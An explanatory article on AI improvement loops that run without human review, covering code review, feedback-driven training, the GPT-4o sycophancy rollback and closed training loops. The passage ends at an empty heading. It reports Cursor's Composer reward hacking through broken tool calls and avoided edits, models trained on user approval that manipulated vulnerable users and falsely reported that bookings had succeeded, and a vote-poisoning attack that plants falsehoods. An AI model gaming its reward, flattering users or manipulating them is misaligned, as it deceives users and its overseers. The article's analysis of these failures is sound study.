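# AI improvement loops that run without human review

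## The AI development cycle and what a human reviewer does in it

An AI improvement loop is a repeated cycle of gathering feedback on an AI system, changing the system, testing the change and releasing it. For most of AI's history, people carried out every step. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code entering its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers there still choose the goals and review Claude's code.

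A fully automatic loop would run without that review. Many organisations require a named person to sign off on a change before it takes effect. Removing this sign-off is technically trivial, since someone only has to delete a required click. Whether the loop then keeps improving anything depends on what the reviewer was contributing, which differs from step to step.

### The seven steps

In a hypothetical example, a company's customer-support assistant answers questions about orders, refunds and accounts. A language model writes the replies. The model is surrounded by a harness, the instructions, tools, memory and code that make it an agent, meaning a system that can look up an order or issue a refund as well as talk about one. An evaluator, such as a test suite or a second AI model that grades answers, scores each proposed change to the assistant. The acceptance gate is the rule that determines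 from those scores whether the change goes live.

| Step | In the support assistant | What a reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect feedback | Software gathers ratings, repeat contacts and abandoned chats | Knows which complaints concern the assistant and which concern the refund policy |
| 2. Choose a goal | "Resolve more billing questions without a handover to staff" | Judges whether reaching the goal would serve customers |
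| 3. Make a change | An AI agent rewrites an instruction or adds a tool | Checks that the change addresses the goal and touches nothing else |
| 4. Test it | The evaluator scores the new version on past tickets | Looks for faults that the tests do not cover |
| 5. Release it | The new version replaces the old one | Can refuse, and puts a name to the approval |
| 6. Watch it | Monitors track complaints, errors and costs | Notices harm that nobody thought to measure, and can halt the loop |
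| 7. Undo it if needed | An operator restores an earlier version (a rollback) | Decides that the damage warrants it, and answers for the delay |

Across these steps, a reviewer judges the purpose of the work, detects faults, has the authority to stop the work, and can be held responsible for it. Programmers have the longest record of such reviewing, which they call code review. A colleague reads a proposed change, comments on it, and accepts or rejects it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large software company about code review and surveyed 2,590 others.

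Reviewers are spending more of their time judging whether a change serves its purpose. Of the 322 developers who answered questions on how reviewing had changed since AI began to write code, 71% said that their attention had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. 56% said they spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem. In addition, 44% said that developers discuss design with reviewers beforehand less than they used to, while 20% disagreed. Some of the judgment that used to happen in conversation before any code existed therefore now falls to whoever reviews the finished change. These are developers' own impressions from a single firm, but they fit what one would expect when writing code takes less effort. In the support assistant, for example, a change might reduce handovers to staff by making the handover button hard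 to find. A reviewer would see at once that this meets the goal as written but isn't what anyone intended.

Human reviewers have a weaker record of catching faults than the word "oversight" suggests. Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed code changes before they merge. In a retrospective check on older code, the company found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which its engineers had missed. Neither the tool nor the engineers can serve as a standard for judging the other, and the check does not show how many faults the engineers had caught that the tool would have missed. Developers told Newman and colleagues that larger and more numerous changes lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI tools for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not.

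The authority to stop a release is separate from the skill of finding faults. A tester can report a problem, but the release may go ahead anyway, whereas a reviewer whose sign-off is required can hold it back. Organisations disagree about whether a human should have that authority. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and from Debian, the project behind a widely used version of Linux, require human review of every change, citing security and the need for a responsible human.

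A name on an approval is little proof by itself that the person evaluated the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), an analysis of AI-written changes in public code repositories, separates review activity that evaluates a change from activity that does not, because a busy discussion thread can contain no judgment of the change. The name does identify someone whom a customer, a manager or a court can ask for the reasons behind the approval.

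Code review is also usually meant to spread knowledge of the code among colleagues and give the team a sense of shared ownership. Half of the developers who answered the question said review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed. A loop with no reviewers would lose these benefits. The loss would matter most at step seven, when someone who has read none of the changes has to work out which one caused the damage.

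### What reading everything would cost

Suppose the support assistant's loop proposes 1,000 changes a day. About 125 pass the acceptance gate, and a new version goes out every six hours, so each release carries about 31 changes. If a reviewer needs one hour to read an accepted change, review takes 125 hours a day, or 875 hours a week because the loop also runs at weekends. The company would need about 22 reviewers working forty-hour weeks. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues reviews for 6 to 10 hours a week alongside other work. At that rate, reviewing the assistant's changes would take all the reviewing time of roughly 90 to 145 developers.

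An hour may be too much for a one-line edit to an instruction. At five minutes per change, the total falls to about ten and a half hours a day, which is still more than one full-time job. A reviewer reading twelve changes an hour without a break could not be expected to judge the purpose of each one well. These totals also exclude the 875 proposals that the gate rejects each day, some of which were presumably good.

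The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review has become a bottleneck there. The company says this measure of quantity overstates the gain in productivity.

### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes three degrees of automation according to who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, software generates and scores changes, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, tests and applies its own changes with no human review.

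With a human in the loop, about 22 reviewers read every accepted change to the support assistant. With a human on the loop, one engineer might sample a few dozen changes a week and approve each of the 28 weekly releases. In a closed loop, changes that pass the gate go to the live system without human review.

The distinction between on the loop and closed is less clear in practice than in theory. An engineer who approves 28 releases a week, each with about 31 changes, and has never refused one controls release in name only. Conversely, a loop that looks closed can depend on a person whom nobody counts as part of it. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules and tested the results, but its user was the evaluator. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program's success depended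 heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

Language models went through something similar. In early work, a model criticised and revised its own answers with no outside check. Researchers then found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning this way and sometimes make their answers worse. Almost all the newer systems in Chen and colleagues' survey instead use external feedback, such as the results of running code or querying a database. Chen and colleagues call this a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

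### What the loop is allowed to change

How much a missing reviewer matters also depends on which parts of the system the loop can change. Memory and instructions, the text that the model reads before it answers, are the easiest to change. In the support assistant, this text might include a stored note that customers on an old tariff cannot change their plan online. The rest of the harness is the next easiest, and changes there might include a new refund tool or different code for deciding when to call a member of staff. A loop can also change the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behavior, for instance by training on conversations that ended well. It can change the evaluator by dropping old tickets from the test set or rewording the instructions of the AI model that grades answers. It can also change the research process, which is how it finds and tries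 out improvements. At an AI laboratory, this includes designing and training the next model.

Chen and colleagues sort their papers in much the same way. They group memory, instructions and the rest of the harness with other improvements made during use (393 papers). The other papers cover training (340), evaluators (318), automated research (139), and theory, limits and safety (60).

Researchers differ on which changes are more dangerous. Ren and colleagues divide the field into changes to the model and changes to everything around it, and describe the second kind as faster and more easily reversed. That seems right for a single assistant whose operator keeps old copies of its instructions. Chen and colleagues consider agents that share a library of skills (written procedures with code attached). They argue that a bad weight update stays in one model until someone restores the old weights,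 while a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to every agent that loads it. Both descriptions can be true, because the danger depends on how many systems copy a change before anybody notices, and the kind of file that holds the change is a poor guide to that number.

### A fixed yardstick or a moving one

Changing the evaluator is a different kind of change from any other, and Chen and colleagues base their main distinction on it. Bounded improvement raises a system's performance against a fixed evaluator outside the system. It tends to converge, and an outsider can check its progress. Open-ended improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, so no fixed external evaluator remains. If the support assistant's loop may edit everything except a locked set of 2,000 past tickets, it is bounded. Once the loop may also decide which tickets count, a rising score could mean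 either that the assistant has improved or that the test has become easier.

A closed loop can still operate within limits that people set. The closest example to a fully closed loop in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds and several weeks. People fixed the objective and the range of things the system could try. With no human in the loop, it then proposed changes to data and method, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth of about 4,000.

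Such systems are rare in the literature. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded improvement with a human on the loop, and Chen and colleagues describe the closed-loop row of their chart as "sparse everywhere". They consider a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator the most consequential combination, because that is where bounded improvement starts to become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones.

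The survey is decent evidence that researchers seldom publish closed loops, but poor evidence about how many companies run them. Its most serious limitation is that it covers only what laboratories publish, and companies have most reason to keep their most advanced loops secret. The sample also favours busy, recent topics, and 74% of it dates from 2026. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, and one person made the corrections.

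The classification also takes the objective as given, as its authors acknowledge. A loop can have an accurate evaluator and stable results while pursuing a goal that is no longer worthwhile. Suppose the company hires more support staff and now wants customers to reach them easily. A loop scored on avoiding handovers will keep avoiding them, and all its metrics will look healthy. A reviewer at step two can notice the problem by judging the goal against criteria from outside the loop, which a closed loop cannot do.

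### Machines that design machines

The idea of an AI improvement loop without people is older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could start designing a better one. He developed the point in talks in 1962 and 1963, which became *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine was willing to explain how to control it. His argument has no step at which anyone checks that each new machine is better than the last.

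*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design built around that check. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite helps. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life. A built-in searcher looks for a proof that switching to the new code now yields higher utility than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The machine may even replace its utility function if it proves that doing so yields higher utility as measured by the old one.

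This design for a closed loop is hard to fault, but nobody can use it on today's systems. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. For a system built on a language model, that rules out almost all improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains an extra testing tool. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. A stronger theorem prover would not remove the difficulty, because the necessary axioms are missing. To prove that a reworded refund instruction helps, the support assistant would need formal descriptions of how its model responds to the new wording and how customers respond to the model, and no one has either.

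People regularly approve changes on evidence well short of proof, and they are often right. Schmidhuber is therefore too quick to answer that "humans cannot do much either" when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, lets it modify its own code, and runs each new version on standard programming problems. Versions that still work and can still edit code go into an archive, which the system uses to produce later versions. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model's weights and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed. The approach assumes that an agent that scores better on programming problems is also better at reprogramming itself, which is plausible for a coding agent.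 The same assumption would fail for a support assistant, because skill at answering refund questions has little to do with skill at rewriting its own software.

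## Turning user feedback into changes

A human reviewer who reads complaints about a customer support assistant can tell whether the customer is unhappy about a bad answer or a late parcel. An automatic loop has to infer what went wrong and what to change from only the ratings, messages and records that customers leave.

### What each kind of feedback measures

Most users never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant in spring 2025. Over nine weeks, they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 0.6% of turns. The researchers had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message, because someone who writes "this doesn't work" has in effect judged the previous answer. The model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand,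 the model's label was right 75% of the time.

| Feedback | How many users give it | When it arrives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Very few (0.6% of turns at Google) | At once, or when the conversation ends | How the user feels about the answer |
| Correction, or the tone of the next message | More (about 8% of turns at Google) | With the next message | Whether the answer fitted the request, in the user's opinion |
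| Complaint or support ticket | Those annoyed enough to write | Hours or days later | A problem worth reporting, whoever caused it |
| Abandoned session | Everyone who leaves, at no effort | When the session ends | Very little alone, since the user may be satisfied or may have given up |
| Task outcome | Every user whose case leaves a record | Minutes to weeks later | Whether the refund went through or the code stayed in use |

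Every row except the last measures what someone thought of the outcome rather than the outcome itself. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two other possible explanations for a negative reply, a badly phrased request and a refusal by the model. Even a justified complaint can be too vague to act on. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, knew what to ask for but said "I can't phrase it so the model understands".

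Users also can't report failures they don't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built small agents that worked during the day and trained every night on the attempts judged successful. In one set-up, a separate model judged each attempt by reading the user's reaction. Kongsilp tested this in a customer-service simulation where customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. The model read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Reading the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that the task had failed.

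### From a correction to a page or a rule

Adding to documentation or memory requires the least effort from users, who only have to ask a question the existing text doesn't answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Masoero (2026) describes such a loop at Amazon, for the support queue of an A/B testing service (A/B tests give two groups of users different versions of something). When a ticket arrives, an agent drafts an answer from the documentation alone, and the engineer on call writes the real one. A second agent compares the two and lists what the engineer knew that the documentation lacked. A third agent drafts the missing text in under five minutes, and a person approves it before it goes live.

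One user, for example, asked why a long analysis job had disappeared. The agent gave plausible but wrong explanations based on the documentation. The engineer knew that a scheduled patch had reset the machine and that the restarted job faced an undocumented time limit.

In 43 days the system processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. For 35 of these gaps, Masoero had the agent answer the original ticket again using the repaired documentation, and a panel of AI judges preferred the new answer 71.4% of the time. This is an easy test, since each repair was based on the same ticket the agent then answered. Masoero did not test related tickets or measure the reviewers' time, so it is unclear whether the loop saves work overall.

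The loop depends more on the engineer who answers the ticket than on the visible human approval at the end. The engineer's answer shows that the agent's draft is incomplete. Amazon would lose the source of the corrections if the agent handled every ticket alone.

A standing rule goes further than a page because it uses one correction to forbid a whole class of mistakes. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a file of such rules that coding agents at Microsoft load at the start of every session. When an engineer accepts a reviewer's comment on the agent's code and decides that the mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere, the comment becomes a rule. The file grew from 5 to 18 behavioral rules in four weeks. Seven came from human reviewers, and the rest came from automated review tools, production failures and the agents'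 own analysis.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine mistakes, and none recurred over what they count as 74 "session-exposures". But that count includes every session after each rule was adopted, whether or not the agent had occasion to make the mistake, and there was no comparison group. In one case, one rule required agents to dispose of every object of a certain type, while another forbade them to dispose of one variety of it. A code review exposed the contradiction, and the team narrowed the first rule.

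This route assumes that the person giving feedback is right about the general case as well as their own. That's reasonable for a colleague who has read the code. But a customer who tells the support assistant "you should have refunded me" may be mistaken about the policy, and if the loop turned that complaint into a rule, the assistant would refund everyone who asked.

### From a complaint to the part at fault

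A customer who correctly reports a failure seldom knows which part of the system failed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop devoted mostly to finding that part. The loop runs after-sales support for Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, in seven regions including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. Its purpose was to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been answering customers, with a cheaper in-house model of 31 billion parameters.

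An outside AI model continuously checks the in-house model's conversations for faults, using the dialogue, the order records and the results of tool calls as evidence. A low rating can flag a conversation for attention but isn't proof of a fault. An independent review step then challenges each finding. For every confirmed fault, the system looks for the cause, where possible by replaying the case with a different model, instruction or tool. If an instruction was ambiguous or a tool broke, engineers repair the harness. Only the in-house model's own errors lead to training, so that it doesn't learn to work around a broken tool.

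Training targets one decision at a time. The system cuts the conversation at the model's first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction that the model could have justified with the information available at that point. It then gives the diagnosis and the correction to a frozen copy of the model. The copy being trained receives neither and makes the decision again. Training adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the frozen copy.

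Over five rounds between late July and mid-October 2026, the rate of confirmed faults on a fixed set of 559 simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The share of cases that the model handled correctly from start to finish rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.4. Among real customers who left a rating, satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it, but that lead could easily be due to chance. Engineers also changed the harness between versions, so training may not explain the whole trend.

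The acceptance gate averages the percentage of simulated cases passed and the percentage of cases without a confirmed fault. The second percentage is not enough on its own, because a model can avoid faults by passing customers on to someone else. Jiang and colleagues used the same corrections to train a model with a common method that teaches it to prefer the corrected answer over the faulty one. This model had a fault rate of 1.88%, lower than the version they deployed, but it achieved this by handing customers to human staff in the first turn, and it passed only 15.1% of the cases. Its average was 56.6, against 96.1 for the deployed version.

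The company ultimately judges the system by customer satisfaction, but Jiang and colleagues chose not to train on it. Most customers never leave a rating, those who do leave it at the end of the conversation, and a late courier or cold food can lower the rating. The team therefore uses customers' experience to help decide whether a new version is good, and other evidence to decide what the model should have done. People are still involved at three points: engineers and business owners repair everything outside the model, staff may examine cases left unresolved by the inspection, and a person approves each release.

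### Training on live reactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its model on how users respond. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of the model, Composer, as often as every five hours. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from sessions with the current version. Software converts users' responses into rewards, training updates all the weights, and tests check for regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

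The short cycle also keeps the feedback current. Reactions to the current version are a better guide than reactions to an older one, and training on stale reactions makes it easier to push a habit past the point where it helps. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are modest, though the first reflects what users did with the code and doesn't depend on anyone clicking a feedback button.

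The loop also produced reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Engineers saw in their monitoring that the proportion of responses containing edits had fallen, and they changed the reward.

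In both cases the model improved its score by avoiding situations in which it could score badly. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to go unnoticed in live use than in simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will object. They describe each attempt as a bug report. The argument is persuasive for an agent that stops editing code, provided somebody reads the report, as engineers at Cursor did. The account includes no mention of anyone approving individual versions. The argument is much weaker for faults that users enjoy, because users are less likely to object to them.

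### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honesty. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, the update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

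OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. An A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late that night, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter and earlier account, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates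 how much the new rating signal contributed. In the later one, OpenAI says only that the signal probably amplified the shift.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers at the time. An automatic loop that trains on approval and then tests for approval would score the same update as an improvement and pass it. People were in charge throughout this release, so the case doesn't show that human sign-off is enough. But the only warning before the release came from testers who could not quantify their unease, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on such evidence even when the A/B results look good.

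### Approval that departs from the user's interest

Researchers had already produced a worse version of this fault on purpose. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the approval of simulated users. Some models learned to encourage harmful habits, and others learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had not. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training, or filtering the training data with another AI model, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

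Results from simulated users prove little about real ones, but later evidence from real conversations points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people who had sent messages written by the model later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they acknowledge that some users may want to defer to the model. Even so, a loop rewarded for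 ratings would tend to produce more of these exchanges.

Ordinary politeness can also mislead a loop. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, agents shopped in a simulated online store for users who reacted as people do. One user, for whom the agent had bought nothing, thanked it warmly for trying and left. The model that read users' reactions gave this one the top score. After learning from one to three such farewells on their first night, three of five agents almost entirely stopped completing purchases and never recovered. Kongsilp then had this model first check whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of five agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true outcome. They then slowly got worse because there were too few clear verdicts to learn from.

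A company can detect this fault only if it records outcomes separately from approval. In the support assistant, the warning sign would be more thanks and good ratings while refunds still failed and the same customers came back the next day.

### Too few raters, and hostile ones

Suppose the support assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and leaves 9,000 customers satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 5% of the others leave a rating, the company receives 90 good ratings and 50 bad ones. About 36% of the ratings are bad, although only 10% of customers are unhappy. Suppose a change then makes the rating button harder to find after a failed refund, so that only 2.5% of unhappy customers use it. Bad ratings fall to 25 out of 115, or 22%. A loop that trains on ratings would keep that change, even though it didn't improve the service for anyone.

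The company could expose this distortion by comparing customers who give ratings with those who don't, using something it records for all customers, such as repeat contacts. It would have to compare different kinds of customer separately, because an overall average would still miss a model that mistreats 2% of users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. CARE deals with part of the problem by reserving some of its inspection capacity to sample borderline conversations, as well as rare or apparently harmless ones, where unfamiliar faults might otherwise go unseen.

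With so few ratings, one person's votes carry a lot of weight. Someone who added 20 votes to the original 140 would supply an eighth of that day's total. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one ordinary user can alter a model for everybody using only prompts and votes. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the attacker prompts it until it produces the wanted falsehood, then votes for that answer. Once the company trains on the votes, the falsehood can turn up in other people's conversations. The researchers used this method to plant invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news.

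Each of these votes is a legitimate use of the button, which makes the attack hard to filter out. An operator could look for votes that cluster on a few accounts or on one odd claim, and could question each new version about that claim before release. A patient attacker with many accounts would probably escape the first check. If the feedback is used to edit documentation, anyone can read the false statement and delete it, but nobody can find it by reading the weights of a model trained on the feedback.

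### The case for using feedback automatically

Users run into problems that no reviewer would think to look for. One customer in Masoero's pilot asked how three technical documents were related. The agent explained the relationship correctly and recorded no gap. It identified the missing link as a fault only after the customer suggested a cross-reference to save others from "the same scavenger hunt". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revised using the user's comment with answers it revised from the conversation alone. It concludes that the comment contains something the model can't work out for itself.

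Some failures appear only once a system is in use. The first version of CARE's in-house model learned from records of earlier conversations. It resolved far more simulated cases than the untrained model it started from, but had a higher rate of confirmed faults (6.42% against 5.59%). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to errors that arise only when the model acts on its own, which no one could have listed beforehand.

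Speed is the other advantage. User feedback, which had helped cause the GPT-4o failure, also helped OpenAI recognise it within two days. Waiting for a person also leaves problems unfixed for longer. At Amazon, an agent could draft a repair in five minutes, but most of the 92 gaps in the documentation stayed open until a single batch of fixes at the end of the pilot. Until then, customers and their AI tools kept getting incomplete information.

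There is fairly good evidence that feedback can be collected and diagnosed automatically, but poor evidence that user approval can be trusted as a reward outside tasks like coding, where users soon see whether the result works. For example, a complaint that a refund never arrived could start a repair to the support assistant without anyone reading it, because payment records show whether the customer is right. But if a customer gives a thumbs-up to a kindly worded refusal, someone still has to check the refusal against the refund policy, because no record shows whether it was correct.

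## Choosing what to improve and making the change

Once a loop has traced complaints to their causes, it usually has more possible fixes than it can make. In the same week, the support assistant's customers might struggle with refunds, delivery dates and changes of address. Deciding which of these problems are worth the effort takes a different ability from fixing them, which might involve rewriting an instruction, building a tool or running training.

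AI agents have become very good at making improvements that someone else has specified. Given a goal and a score, they have matched or beaten skilled people. There is much less evidence on whether they can decide which improvements are worth making, and some of it is discouraging.

### Four rounds of training without a person

The best-documented example of agents carrying out a specified improvement is a closed loop that came eighth of about 4,000 entries in a public contest. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *A-Evolve-Training* how they built the loop at Amazon and used it to post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. Post-training shapes a model for particular kinds of work after it has learned from a large body of general text. The contest consisted of logic puzzles in which a model has to work out a hidden rule and apply it, for example to strings of bits or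 to equations.

Before the loop started, people built and checked a workspace containing the starting model, the data preparation code, the training code and the tests. They also wrote permanent instructions that the agent directing the search could read but not edit. These required the agent to use the contest's leaderboard to judge whether a change had helped, and to move to a different kind of change if the leaderboard score stalled for two rounds. Once the loop started, nobody intervened until the final submission.

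Each round had four steps:

1. Eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of the workspace. One ran the original recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. Each of the other seven explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule.
2. The agents edited the recipe, launched training jobs, fixed whatever broke and tested the resulting models at several points in training.
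3. A collector agent combined the eight reports with the latest leaderboard scores in a standard form.
4. The directing agent rewrote the search policy for the next round. It updated the recommended settings, dropped unpromising lines and added to a list headed "Don't waste budget on".

The next eight agents inherited only the search policy and started again from the original workspace, even if the previous round had found a better recipe. This let the directing agent compare a result from round four directly with one from round one. The team had first tried to imitate a human research group, with separate agents for data, training and evaluation that handed work to one another, but that design failed. Shi and colleagues think one reason is that each handover passed on unnoticed variation along with the intended change, so the scores no longer showed which changes had helped.

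Comparability matters more at 30 billion parameters because a mistake wastes more compute and each repeat is a full training run of a large model. Public demonstrations of automated research usually use models of about 124 million parameters, which an agent can train many times to average out chance.

### When the internal score stopped helping

The agents measured progress by a development score from their own tests and by their score on the public leaderboard. Both scores rose together for two rounds.

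| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Nothing yet (the starting recipe that people wrote) |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Adjusted basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Combined earlier gains and began to allow for chance variation |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Concentrated on the weakest-looking puzzles |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | Rebalanced the data and changed how they picked the best saved model |

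In round three, the agents raised the model's score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score reached a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When agents then gave the equation puzzles less weight in training, the score on those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not. The puzzles had not been limiting the leaderboard score, although they had looked like the model's main weakness. For round four, the directing agent therefore asked for changes that might lower the development score while raising the leaderboard score.

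Shi and colleagues are generous to call this a discovery on the grounds that the loop "changed what counted as evidence". The permanent instructions already ranked the leaderboard above the development score and required the directing agent to use the gap between them as a signal. The agents did make the useful finding, which their operators had not told them, that their own tests had stopped predicting the leaderboard score. But they had no way to question whether the leaderboard measured anything worthwhile, so they would have kept getting better at the puzzles even if the puzzles had been a poor test of reasoning.

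The result also rests on one campaign with one starting model and one contest. The final increase from 0.85 to 0.86 is small, and it came after chance variation had grown large enough to make small gains on the development score unreliable. The team has since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. Those runs show that the loop can run to completion at those sizes, but not how well it performs, because there were no human entries to compare against.

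### Other loops with a fixed goal

Two better-known systems are more limited in what they can change. One of them, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, edits a program that people give it, such as a scheduling routine, a mathematical procedure or low-level hardware code. A language model proposes the edits, and an automatic evaluator scores each new version. AlphaEvolve found a faster method of multiplying matrices, an operation that AI models perform constantly. Chen and colleagues point out that such algorithms can feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI.

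Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, tries to improve how a small language model is trained. At this scale, the possible changes are mostly to the model's dimensions and the settings of the procedure that adjusts its weights. Each experiment lasts five minutes, so one machine could run up to 288 a day, and a bad idea wastes only five minutes. People decide what counts as better, as they do for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code but not the programming problems it is tested on.

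When the goal is fixed and each attempt takes few resources, agents can now outperform people by a wide margin. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model as much as possible without failing its correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. But the comparison between models and people is fair because both start from the same code.

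Anthropic's agents had more freedom in a study the company published in April 2026. They worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23%.

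The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, though, while two people working forty-hour weeks would have put in about 80, so the result does not compare what a person and an agent can do in the same time. It is still impressive for its cost, because computing came to roughly $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. More seriously, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which a loop could not have detected from the 97% result alone.

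### Choosing the next step

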